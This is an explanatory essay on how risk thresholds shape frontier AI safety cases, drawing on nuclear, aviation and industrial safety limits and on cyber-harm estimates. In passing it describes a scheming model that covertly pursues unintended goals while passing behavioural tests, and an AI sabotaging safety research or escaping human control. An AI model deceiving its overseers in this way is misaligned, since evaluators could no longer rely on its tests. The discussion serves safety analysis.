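# Risk thresholds in AI safety cases and how they affect whether the argument can convince

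## What does a safety case claim, and where does the risk threshold enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and offshore oil platforms, usually before a large decision such as whether to license a plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's entry into formal use to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Before the method spread, most of these industries had treated safety as a matter of following design rules, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook confidence in that approach. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue convincingly that the system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until then (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

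Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Calling a system "safe enough" requires someone to decide what level of risk is low enough. In aviation or nuclear power, a regulator has usually set that level, but AI developers mostly work without a set level.

### The parts of a safety case

A company about to release a model that is good at writing code might worry that criminals will use it to break into computer systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how the company could argue that release is safe. The argument's top-level claim, the conclusion that everything else supports, is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test this claim directly, so the developer splits it into sub-claims, one about known kinds of attack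 and one about new kinds.

The branch about known attacks gets more concrete at each step. The developer first describes scenarios, such as a person with no technical training using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity would. It picks the easiest scenarios that could still do harm, reasoning that a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. It then chooses tasks to stand in for the scenarios and uses the model's results on them as evidence. Here the tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

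Each step down this chain depends on an assumption. Splitting cyber risk into scenarios works only if the list of scenarios is complete, and using exercises in place of real attacks works only if the exercises are realistic. Goemans and colleagues include these assumptions in the diagram as separate claims, so critics can see which ones to challenge.

A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a report of a novice who broke into a water utility with the model's help. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as testers having given the model too few attempts. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the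 evidence to the claim, such as failure at exercises showing little about real networks. In one safety case fragment they work through, the developer has successfully tested an emergency procedure for taking the model offline, and the defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure.

Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its sub-claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The objection has merit, because the evidence consists largely of plans to watch for new attacks and respond to them. A good plan of that kind shows that the company would notice trouble, but not that there will be none.

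The cyber example is an inability argument, one of four kinds that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the system cannot cause the harm given the monitoring and restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
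- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable. The evidence is harder to get further down the list. A scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to behave well, might pass every behavioural test that a trustworthiness argument relies on.

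### What "acceptable risk" leaves blank

Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave "unacceptable" undefined in the top-level claim. They argue that tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that the field does not have, and they assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided what risk is acceptable, taking the benefits into account. That is a defensible choice for a template, but it means two reviewers can agree about every test result and still disagree about the conclusion, because one has a limit of 1 in 100 in mind and the other 1 in a million.

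A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that counts as acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries define their thresholds, and its account suggests that a threshold is meaningful only once someone has specified five things.

A risk threshold applies to a particular harm, such as deaths, economic damage, or a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, and the meaning of the number depends on how much that category includes. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total hardly changed, but someone comparing only 30 with 100 would think the rule had become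 about three times looser.

The threshold also needs a probability. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a system's deployment as an example for catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes. Buhl and colleagues give 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Both figures are only illustrations, but if a deployment lasts about a year, they differ by a factor of ten thousand for harms of roughly similar size. The phrase "acceptable risk" can therefore cover very different probabilities.

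The period a risk threshold covers matters because risk accumulates. A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to about 1 in 100 over a decade. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that building a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year window would miss it.

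A threshold also has to specify whether it covers one system, one company, or the whole industry. A safety case normally concerns a single system. Suppose ten companies each run four systems, and each system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4% a year, even if all forty safety cases are correct. Risks also add up within a single system, so cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control may each be tolerable while their sum is not. Goemans and colleagues require the developer to argue separately that the sum is acceptable.

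The last blank is the baseline. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a developer may prefer to count only its system's marginal risk, the risk it adds to some starting point. Koessler and colleagues generally favour this for harms that already exist, provided the increase is stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. But marginal risk depends on the starting point, and developers use different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found them comparing their systems with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each release is compared with the one before and may add 0.1 percentage points of risk, ten releases can add a full percentage point without any of their safety cases containing a false statement.

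With all five blanks filled, the claim about the coding model might read as follows (the figures are placeholders):

> Offering this model through the company's own interface, with its present safeguards, raises the probability of a major cyberattack in the twelve months after release by less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with withholding the model while all other tools stay available. A major cyberattack is one that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, anywhere in the world.

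Perhaps nobody can yet support this claim, but it is specific enough for reviewers to know what they disagree about. The words "with its present safeguards" mean that it concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards.

### The bound and the confidence in it

Suppose the developer now writes that the risk is "under 1 in 1,000 a year, with 95% confidence". That phrase contains two probabilities. The 1 in 1,000 is an upper bound on how likely the harm is in a year. The 95% is the assessor's confidence, meaning their degree of belief that the bound is true, and the remaining 5% is their doubt.

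Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and is right about sun 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the forecasting and the reasons behind it, not the forecast itself. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because a forecaster has a long record to check against and no AI developer has a record of catastrophes predicted and avoided. Confidence in a safety case therefore depends on judgement much more than the forecaster's figure does.

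The two numbers can move independently. Another month of testing might raise confidence from 80% to 95% while the bound stays where it was. And a low bound held with weak confidence may reassure a decision-maker less than it seems to, which becomes visible once the two are combined into an expected risk: the single probability of harm obtained by averaging over everything the assessor is unsure of. In the simplest case,

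expected risk = confidence × (risk if the bound holds) + doubt × (risk if the bound fails).

Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the bound holds and 1 in 50 if it fails. With 95% confidence that the bound holds, the expected risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, or about 1 in 500. That is about twice the bound, and slightly more than half of it comes from the 5% chance that the bound fails. Barrett and colleagues say more generally that belief in a system's safety depends on both the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument, but they don't commit to a formula. Whoever sets a threshold needs to specify whether it limits the bound or the expected risk, because a system can meet one limit and exceed the other.

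### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Most of the limits that AI companies have published are capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, rather than risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds were the most common kind in company policies in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies still usually use them in place of a stated level of risk.

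Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk because it is easier to measure. A developer can test whether a model completes a task. To estimate the resulting harm, it would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are and how well their targets can defend themselves, and it has few past incidents to learn from. But the same capability can carry very different risks. A model that lifts novices to apprentice level is less dangerous when few novices want to attack anything and the utilities have fixed their software than when many do and the software is still vulnerable. Judging risk by capability alone can therefore lead to too much caution or too little. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

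They recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first define a risk threshold, then work backwards through the steps that would lead to harm to find the capability at which risk would exceed it. The company would rely mainly on that capability threshold when making decisions. They do not want risk thresholds alone to decide anything while risk estimates remain this unreliable.

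A safety case therefore cannot stop at showing that a model is below the developer's capability threshold. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must also justify the threshold by explaining why a model below it poses no unacceptable risk. That explanation depends on a level of acceptable risk, whether or not anyone writes down a number. The terms can be confusing because, as Koessler and colleagues note, OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" to mean what were really capability thresholds.

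### Convincing to whom?

Safety engineers have long asked for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", a definition quoted by Feakins and colleagues. Convincing the author is not enough, so here an argument counts as convincing if a competent, sceptical reviewer who can inspect the evidence and has no stake in the release would accept the claim at the level stated. The author's own belief is poor evidence that such a reviewer would accept it, especially because a numerical threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn.

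Researchers disagree about how to supply the scepticism. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose explicit task is to find flaws. Clymer and colleagues would go further and have third-party experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as in a trial. The worry is that a reviewer who reads only the developer's argument may never notice what is missing from it. Feakins and colleagues answer that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. They would instead build the safety case throughout development, so that it guides design decisions and doesn't become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a choice already made.

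A reviewer can accept a safety case's claim that the risk is below 5% and still think 5% is outrageous. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established practice, a designated risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk, and that this decision takes more than a sound argument about how large the risk is. A looser threshold might make it easier to convince the reviewer but harder for the owner to justify accepting the risk.

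Three questions remain. How do people choose the threshold, and how do they justify it? How much evidence and confidence are needed to argue that a system meets a given threshold? What does a developer gain from a looser threshold, besides permission to run a larger risk?

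## How do established industries decide how much risk is acceptable?

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, asks developers to state what levels of performance and confidence would be acceptable, and why. In older industries, regulators usually set the acceptable level of risk. Some started from the risk that one person may bear, others from the size of the accident, the number of crashes a fleet may have, or the job that a piece of equipment does.

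### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks that arise from work. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts those risks into three regions, and for fatal risks it gives rough boundaries:

| Annual risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
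| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

"Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable" here. It means society will live with a risk to get some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling the risk properly.

HSE justifies the bottom figure, an extra 1 in a million risk of death a year, by comparing it with other risks. People in Britain face a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, so the addition is tiny. Electricity kills roughly 1 in a million people each year and saves many more. HSE's reasons for the upper limits are less precise. It first proposed 1 in 1,000 for nuclear power stations, as the highest risk that any large group of workers could just tolerate for much of a working life. It set the limit for the public ten times lower because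 other people impose the risk on them. HSE adds that the limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. These reasons justify only an order of magnitude, so they would support 1 in 2,000 about as well as 1 in 1,000.

The exact figure matters less because few industries come near it. In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying. Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from a company's duty, between the two boundaries, to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

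Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant, and a new valve would cut each person's annual risk of death by 2 in 100,000 for 25 years. The valve would prevent half a death on average. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, so the benefit is about £500,000 before discounting. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the owner refuse to spend £600,000 on the valve. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to buy it, because £600,000 is not grossly more than £500,000. HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and it does not excuse a company that cannot afford the measure.

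Often nobody does this calculation. HSE expects companies to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. It assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance between cost and risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the guard stays on even if someone uses the machine for only five minutes.

A safety case under this regime may therefore have to show both that the risk is below the upper limit and that no reasonable improvement remains. Raising the limit would make only the first easier to show. A company whose risk was already well below the limit would gain nothing, because it would still have to justify rejecting the next safety measure.

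HSE doesn't apply the boundaries mechanically. Gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk. At the other end of the scale, HSE treats an activity as unacceptable if nobody can find controls "that one could feel confident would work in practice". Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, largely because exposure to it was so hard to control, and nobody had to show that the risk exceeded a particular number.

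The cost of avoiding a risk can also change the limit. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a limit ten times stricter than the general one for the public. It uses the stricter limit because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

British officials are still arguing about who should choose these numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. Ministers also plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *UK government issues comprehensive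 reforms on nuclear regulation*. That definition could loosen or tighten the standard considerably without changing the 1 in 10,000 figure.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not take into account how many people could die at once. Two industrial sites could each have 100,000 neighbours who face an annual risk of death of 1 in a million. At one site, people would die singly, about one every ten years. The other has a 1 in a million chance each year of an explosion that kills all 100,000. The risk to each neighbour and the average number of deaths are the same at both sites, but few people would regard the sites as equally safe.

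HSE therefore proposes a separate limit for single accidents at major industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE developed this limit using FN-curves, which are graphs of how often accidents kill N or more people. FN-curves don't determine how much risk is tolerable, so HSE based the limit on a political decision. Parliament had discussed the risks from a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged them only just tolerable after improvements.

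A decision by accountable ministers has a legitimacy that an engineers' calculation would lack. But a judgement about one stretch of the Thames is a weak basis for judging other places, and HSE says the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

Regulators permit larger accidents less often partly because, at the same frequency, larger accidents would kill more people on average. An accident that kills exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of one death a century. To keep that average the same for an accident that kills 500, a regulator must cut the permitted frequency tenfold, to once in 50,000 years. A regulator who thinks one disaster with 500 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each would cut it further. How much further is a value judgement, and HSE acknowledges that there is no general agreement on how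 to weigh some kinds of harm against each other, such as the death of a child against that of an elderly person.

Aviation regulators also permit worse failures less often. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the crew may occur about once in 10 million flight-hours. A failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, may occur about once in a billion flight-hours. There is no higher category, so the permitted frequency is the same whether 2 people would die or 400.

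### Working back from a fleet

The limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour is probably the best-known number in safety engineering. It applies to a single catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA traces it to British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.

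Adding up every possible fault to check this total proved onerous. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit on each one and still have three times the intended total risk. The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it keeps them because aircraft designed under its guidance have been acceptably safe in service. It also generally requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen. The case for 10⁻⁹ today therefore depends more on the safety record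 of the whole system of rules than on the original derivation.

Whether one in a billion is strict depends on how many hours the fleet flies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that this rate gives about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not state the flying hours, but one can recover them. If failures occur at a constant rate,

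chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−rate × hours).

At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one occurrence reaches about 0.1 after about 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly that many hours in 30 years if each flew about 3,300 hours a year, or nine hours a day, which is plausible for a busy airliner.

Littlewood and Strigini consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft is likely to have many safety-critical systems. Extending their calculation to all 100 failure conditions supports this view. If each were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures in its lifetime, so the limit is much less extravagant for a fleet than it sounds for one hour and one failure condition.

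### From a failure rate to a list of practices

A factory might rely on an electronic system to shut a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. For this kind of equipment, engineers often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the most demanding, the target is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

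Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes how developers use the levels. They analyse the hazards, define the safety functions that will reduce the risk (here, shutting the valve), and assign a level to each function. For software, the level determines which development activities the standard recommends or highly recommends. A developer must carry out every highly recommended activity or justify its omission to the assessor. Aircraft software has a similar scheme with levels from E to A, and road vehicles have one with levels from A to D.

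The process therefore begins with a failure rate and ends with a list of practices to follow. Graydon points out that an integrity level expresses both the confidence a function needs and, roughly, the confidence the evidence for it provides. The two are easy to confuse. A developer may follow every practice for level 4 without anyone showing that the software fails less than once in 100 million hours.

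Aviation sets no failure rate for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote the explanation in DO-178, the industry's software standard. Its drafters looked at methods for estimating the probability of errors that remain after checking, and none gave results they could trust to the level required. DO-178 calls for good development practice and documentation instead. The FAA still accepts this approach where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, and it asks for more rigorous development where a malfunction would do more harm.

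A good practical argument for relying on practices is that an assessor can check whether a developer reviewed the requirements and ran the planned tests, but has no comparable way to check a claim of 10⁻⁹ for new software. Littlewood and Strigini, presenting this side of the argument, say that requiring the number anyway might add nothing except material for future lawsuits. HSE also reports that good practice controls the risk effectively in most cases.

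Littlewood and Strigini object to leaving software out of the risk calculation. If regulators derived the 10⁻⁹ limit from the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including software design mistakes. Leaving those mistakes out makes the calculation easier, but the result no longer shows that the aircraft is safe enough.

They also doubt that a good process is strong evidence of a good product. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and all n met their reliability target. Someone with no other information should put the probability that the next system will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the new system has about an 8% chance of falling short. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has confirmed the earlier systems met their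 targets.

The objection seems right about what practices can prove, but the measurement is still missing. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protective equipment. The limit for the whole plant could therefore stay strict without anyone having to defend a stronger claim about the software.

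### What the numbers depend on

All of these methods need a harm that people can recognise and count. HSE proposes numerical limits for very few kinds of risk, mainly risks of death. For hazardous chemicals, it often lacked the data to link a worker's exposure to a probability of illness. Where a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe level, HSE set the maximum exposure at the level that was reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control, and required employers to go lower where they reasonably could. That limit reflects what industry could achieve and doesn't directly indicate how many workers would fall ill.

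The methods also need a record of accidents and a count of the people or hours exposed. HSE's figure of 1 death per 43 million rail journeys required counts of both deaths and journeys. Its figure for scuba diving, 1 death per 200,000 dives, depends on an assumption that people in Britain make 3 million dives a year. HSE warns that some of its estimates for major accidents are only expert judgements based on data such as component failure rates, and that all such estimates have large margins of error. The Concorde regulators needed a rough accident rate for existing aircraft before they could start their derivation.

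Engineers sometimes have to certify a system that has no track record of its own. When they cannot validate critical data or assumptions, the FAA expects them to make the analysis or design more conservative. Experience in service may later justify relaxing this, for example with longer intervals between checks. This approach works when early service produces failures that people can survive and learn from, which is much harder to count on if the harm is a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

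## What reasons are given for particular risk levels for advanced AI?

Jackson, Raman and colleagues found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that nobody has published an authoritative and generally accepted set of risk thresholds for advanced AI. People who propose figures mostly borrow their reasoning from older industries. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators choose a level by looking at risks that people already accept, copying another industry's limit, or weighing costs against benefits.

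The most common way to justify a risk level for AI seems to be copying one from another industry. It is also the least helpful, because accepted levels vary so much that someone who already had a figure in mind could probably find an industry that uses it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British authorities accept a probability of 1 in a million a year when companies transport dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities accept only 1 in 100 billion for tunnels and fixed installations.

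### Comparison with risks people already bear

In January 2025 an AI safety researcher proposed limiting the existential risk from an AI company to about 0.25% over the company's lifetime, counting both human extinction and humanity permanently losing control of its future. The limit includes indirect risks, such as thieves stealing a model or a model sabotaging safety research. The researcher was also sympathetic to a limit of 1%.

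The 0.25% figure is a guess at the risk level at which a developer under no outside pressure could reasonably go ahead instead of waiting to make its system safer. If advanced AI would save lives, waiting means that some people die whom it could have saved. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. In rich countries, the annual death rate among people under 50 is about 0.2%. An AI catastrophe of this kind might kill a bit less than half of all people on average, since an AI system could take control without killing everyone.

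The proposal lists these figures without combining them, but a simple calculation gives rough break-even points. Suppose that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and that a year's delay would remove all of the existential risk. With the delay, a person under 50 in a rich country has a 0.2% chance of dying during that year. Without it, their chance of dying from AI is about half the existential risk. These two chances are equal when the existential risk is 0.4%. For an average person in the world, whose chance of dying in the year is 0.7%, they are equal at 1.4%. An existential risk of 0.25% is therefore below both break-even points, and 1% is between them.

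Both assumptions are weak. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even points fall to 0.04% and 0.14%, and 0.25% is too loose. If a year's delay would remove only half of the risk, the original break-even points double, and 0.25% looks strict. The calculation also leaves out other dangers that continue during a delay, such as the collapse of society from some other cause, and human control of the future, which the researcher lists among the things at stake but does not quantify. Like HSE's reasons for its upper limits, these comparisons support an order of magnitude at most.

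A more basic objection is that most people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. The proposal appeals to typical moral views but gives extra weight to the views of people in developed countries, because those countries hold more power. This weighting may help predict what governments would tolerate, but it is a poor reason for exposing everyone else to the risk. Koessler and colleagues list consent as a separate ground for accepting a risk, and HSE's limit for the public is ten times lower than its limit for workers, partly because the risk to the public is imposed by others.

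The benefits would also be uneven. A sick 45-year-old with good health insurance might gladly accept a 0.25% risk for a chance of a cure, but a healthy teenager in a country that gets the cure twenty years later would face the same risk for much less benefit. Regulators can sometimes correct for unequal exposure. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Stricter local limits don't work for a catastrophe that could kill people everywhere.

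### A risk budget for the whole industry

If each company has its own limit, the total risk grows with the number of companies. The researcher who proposed the 0.25% figure would therefore prefer a single risk budget of roughly 0.25% for the entire industry, for all time, with companies trading shares of it as they trade carbon permits. Without such a scheme, a company could estimate its share of the industry and limit itself to the same share of the budget.

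Suppose five companies each release ten generations of models, and the budget is split equally among the fifty models. The last column below shows what happens if everyone misreads the budget as a limit for each model, assuming the risks are independent.

| Budget for the industry | Share per company | Share per model | Total risk if each model uses the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | about 12% |
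| 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | about 39% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 92% |

Even the 5% budget, split equally, allows each model a risk of only 1 in 1,000. A safety case that claims "less than 1% risk" for a single model is therefore much weaker than it sounds, unless very few models will ever be that dangerous. An equal split is unrealistic, though. Early models may pose almost no existential risk, which would leave more of the budget for later ones, but a new competitor would reduce everyone's share.

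Carbon trading works because inspectors can measure emissions. Nobody can measure existential risk, so a company could stretch its allowance by underestimating its risk. The proposal partly addresses this problem by specifying whose estimate counts, since people who start from different assumptions would reach very different figures. It uses the judgement of AI safety researchers whom companies and governments already respect. This leaves open whether anyone could support a claim that the risk is as low as 1 in 20,000.

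### Expected harm

To cover harms that a limit on existential risk doesn't address, such as a blackout or a wave of fraud, a regulator can multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity and limit the total. Koessler and colleagues point out that this puts different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. A company could then notice that it was spending heavily on a cyber risk while neglecting a biological risk ten times as large.

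They concede that a company could get this benefit just by estimating its risks, without setting any threshold. A threshold adds a commitment, because a company that has to choose its limit before it sees the estimate can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The temptation is then to skew the estimate instead. One remedy they suggest is to divide the work among assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate only the chance of obtaining the material and another only the chance of releasing it, so that neither can easily steer the final figure.

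Koessler and colleagues also consider the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that its makers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. They accept this but think it calls for a narrower scope, with thresholds making most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm and where no other developer comes between the AI company and the harm. Another objection is that setting a threshold means deciding what a life is worth, or how much future generations matter. They answer that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model. This seems right, and it is a good reason to make the decisions openly, but it doesn't settle what the threshold should be.

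Setting a risk level requires comparing the harm with the benefits, which regulators have rarely done systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception. They used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per expected death, then required shipping to meet the same ratio. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Revenue also doesn't show whether the people who benefit are the people at risk.

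The comparison also has to allow for errors, because a threshold that is too strict may block a useful model and one that is too loose may permit a disaster. Koessler and colleagues want a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. They do not propose a number for AI, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose one.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds for now. Exceeding a risk threshold could still have direct consequences, such as a duty to inform the board or the regulator, or to run more tests. But a company might find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very useful or the risk estimate looks unreliable. That is understandable while the estimates are so poor, though it also means that the risk threshold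 restrains a company very little when it most wants to proceed.

### Putting expected harm into numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to calculate expected harm for particular models. For each kind of attack, they use the formula

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

They then estimate how much AI adds and sum the results over all kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. That comes to $80 billion. They assume that a very capable model adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed:

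16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year.

The estimated harm from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, totals $67.9 billion a year across ten kinds of attack if anyone can use it through a public interface. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below $1 billion, the company's safeguards would have to cut harmful access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. If the limit were $10 billion, 15% would be enough. In this model, harm is proportional to harmful access, so raising the limit tenfold allows ten times as much of both.

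Anterola and colleagues warn that they chose the inputs to illustrate the method, and that nobody should use them to decide on a release without independent checks. Their starting point, $500 billion of cybercrime a year, could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. For attacks on large companies, they assume that 60% of AI-assisted attempts succeed, because the model completed 6 out of 10 simulated attacks on a corporate network. Multiplying their estimates for each stage of such an attack gives a success rate of about 8% instead.

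The total is over $1 billion at both ends of the range for cybercrime, so the verdict on public release is more reliable than the $67.9 billion figure. But both ends use the same guesses about how many attempts AI adds and how often they succeed. The calculation also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simpler attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

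The $1 billion figure has a weaker basis than the estimate. California's law applies it to the damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total damage from mostly small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. Their calculation therefore estimates how much harm a model might do but gives no reason for permitting $1 billion of it. The trigger they recommend doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once tests showed that it could complete the simulated network attack from start to finish, which no model had done before 2026.

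They decline to give a number for biological weapons. Researchers can correct a bad estimate for cybercrime because there are records of attempts, successes and losses. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these figures, but they have no records to check their estimates against.

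Current tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because they mostly measure knowledge and planning. An attacker has to succeed at several stages, and the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. A model that raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100% can at most double that product, which stays small if the laboratory work usually fails. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that covers every stage, has been validated by other groups, and still leaves models room to improve. They also warn that automated laboratories may be lowering the practical barriers, so today's low figure might rise.

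### When everyone could die

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists examined whether its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the ordinary matter it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Similar collisions happen in space, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One group used observations of stars to calculate that the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million, a limit they called "safe and stringent".

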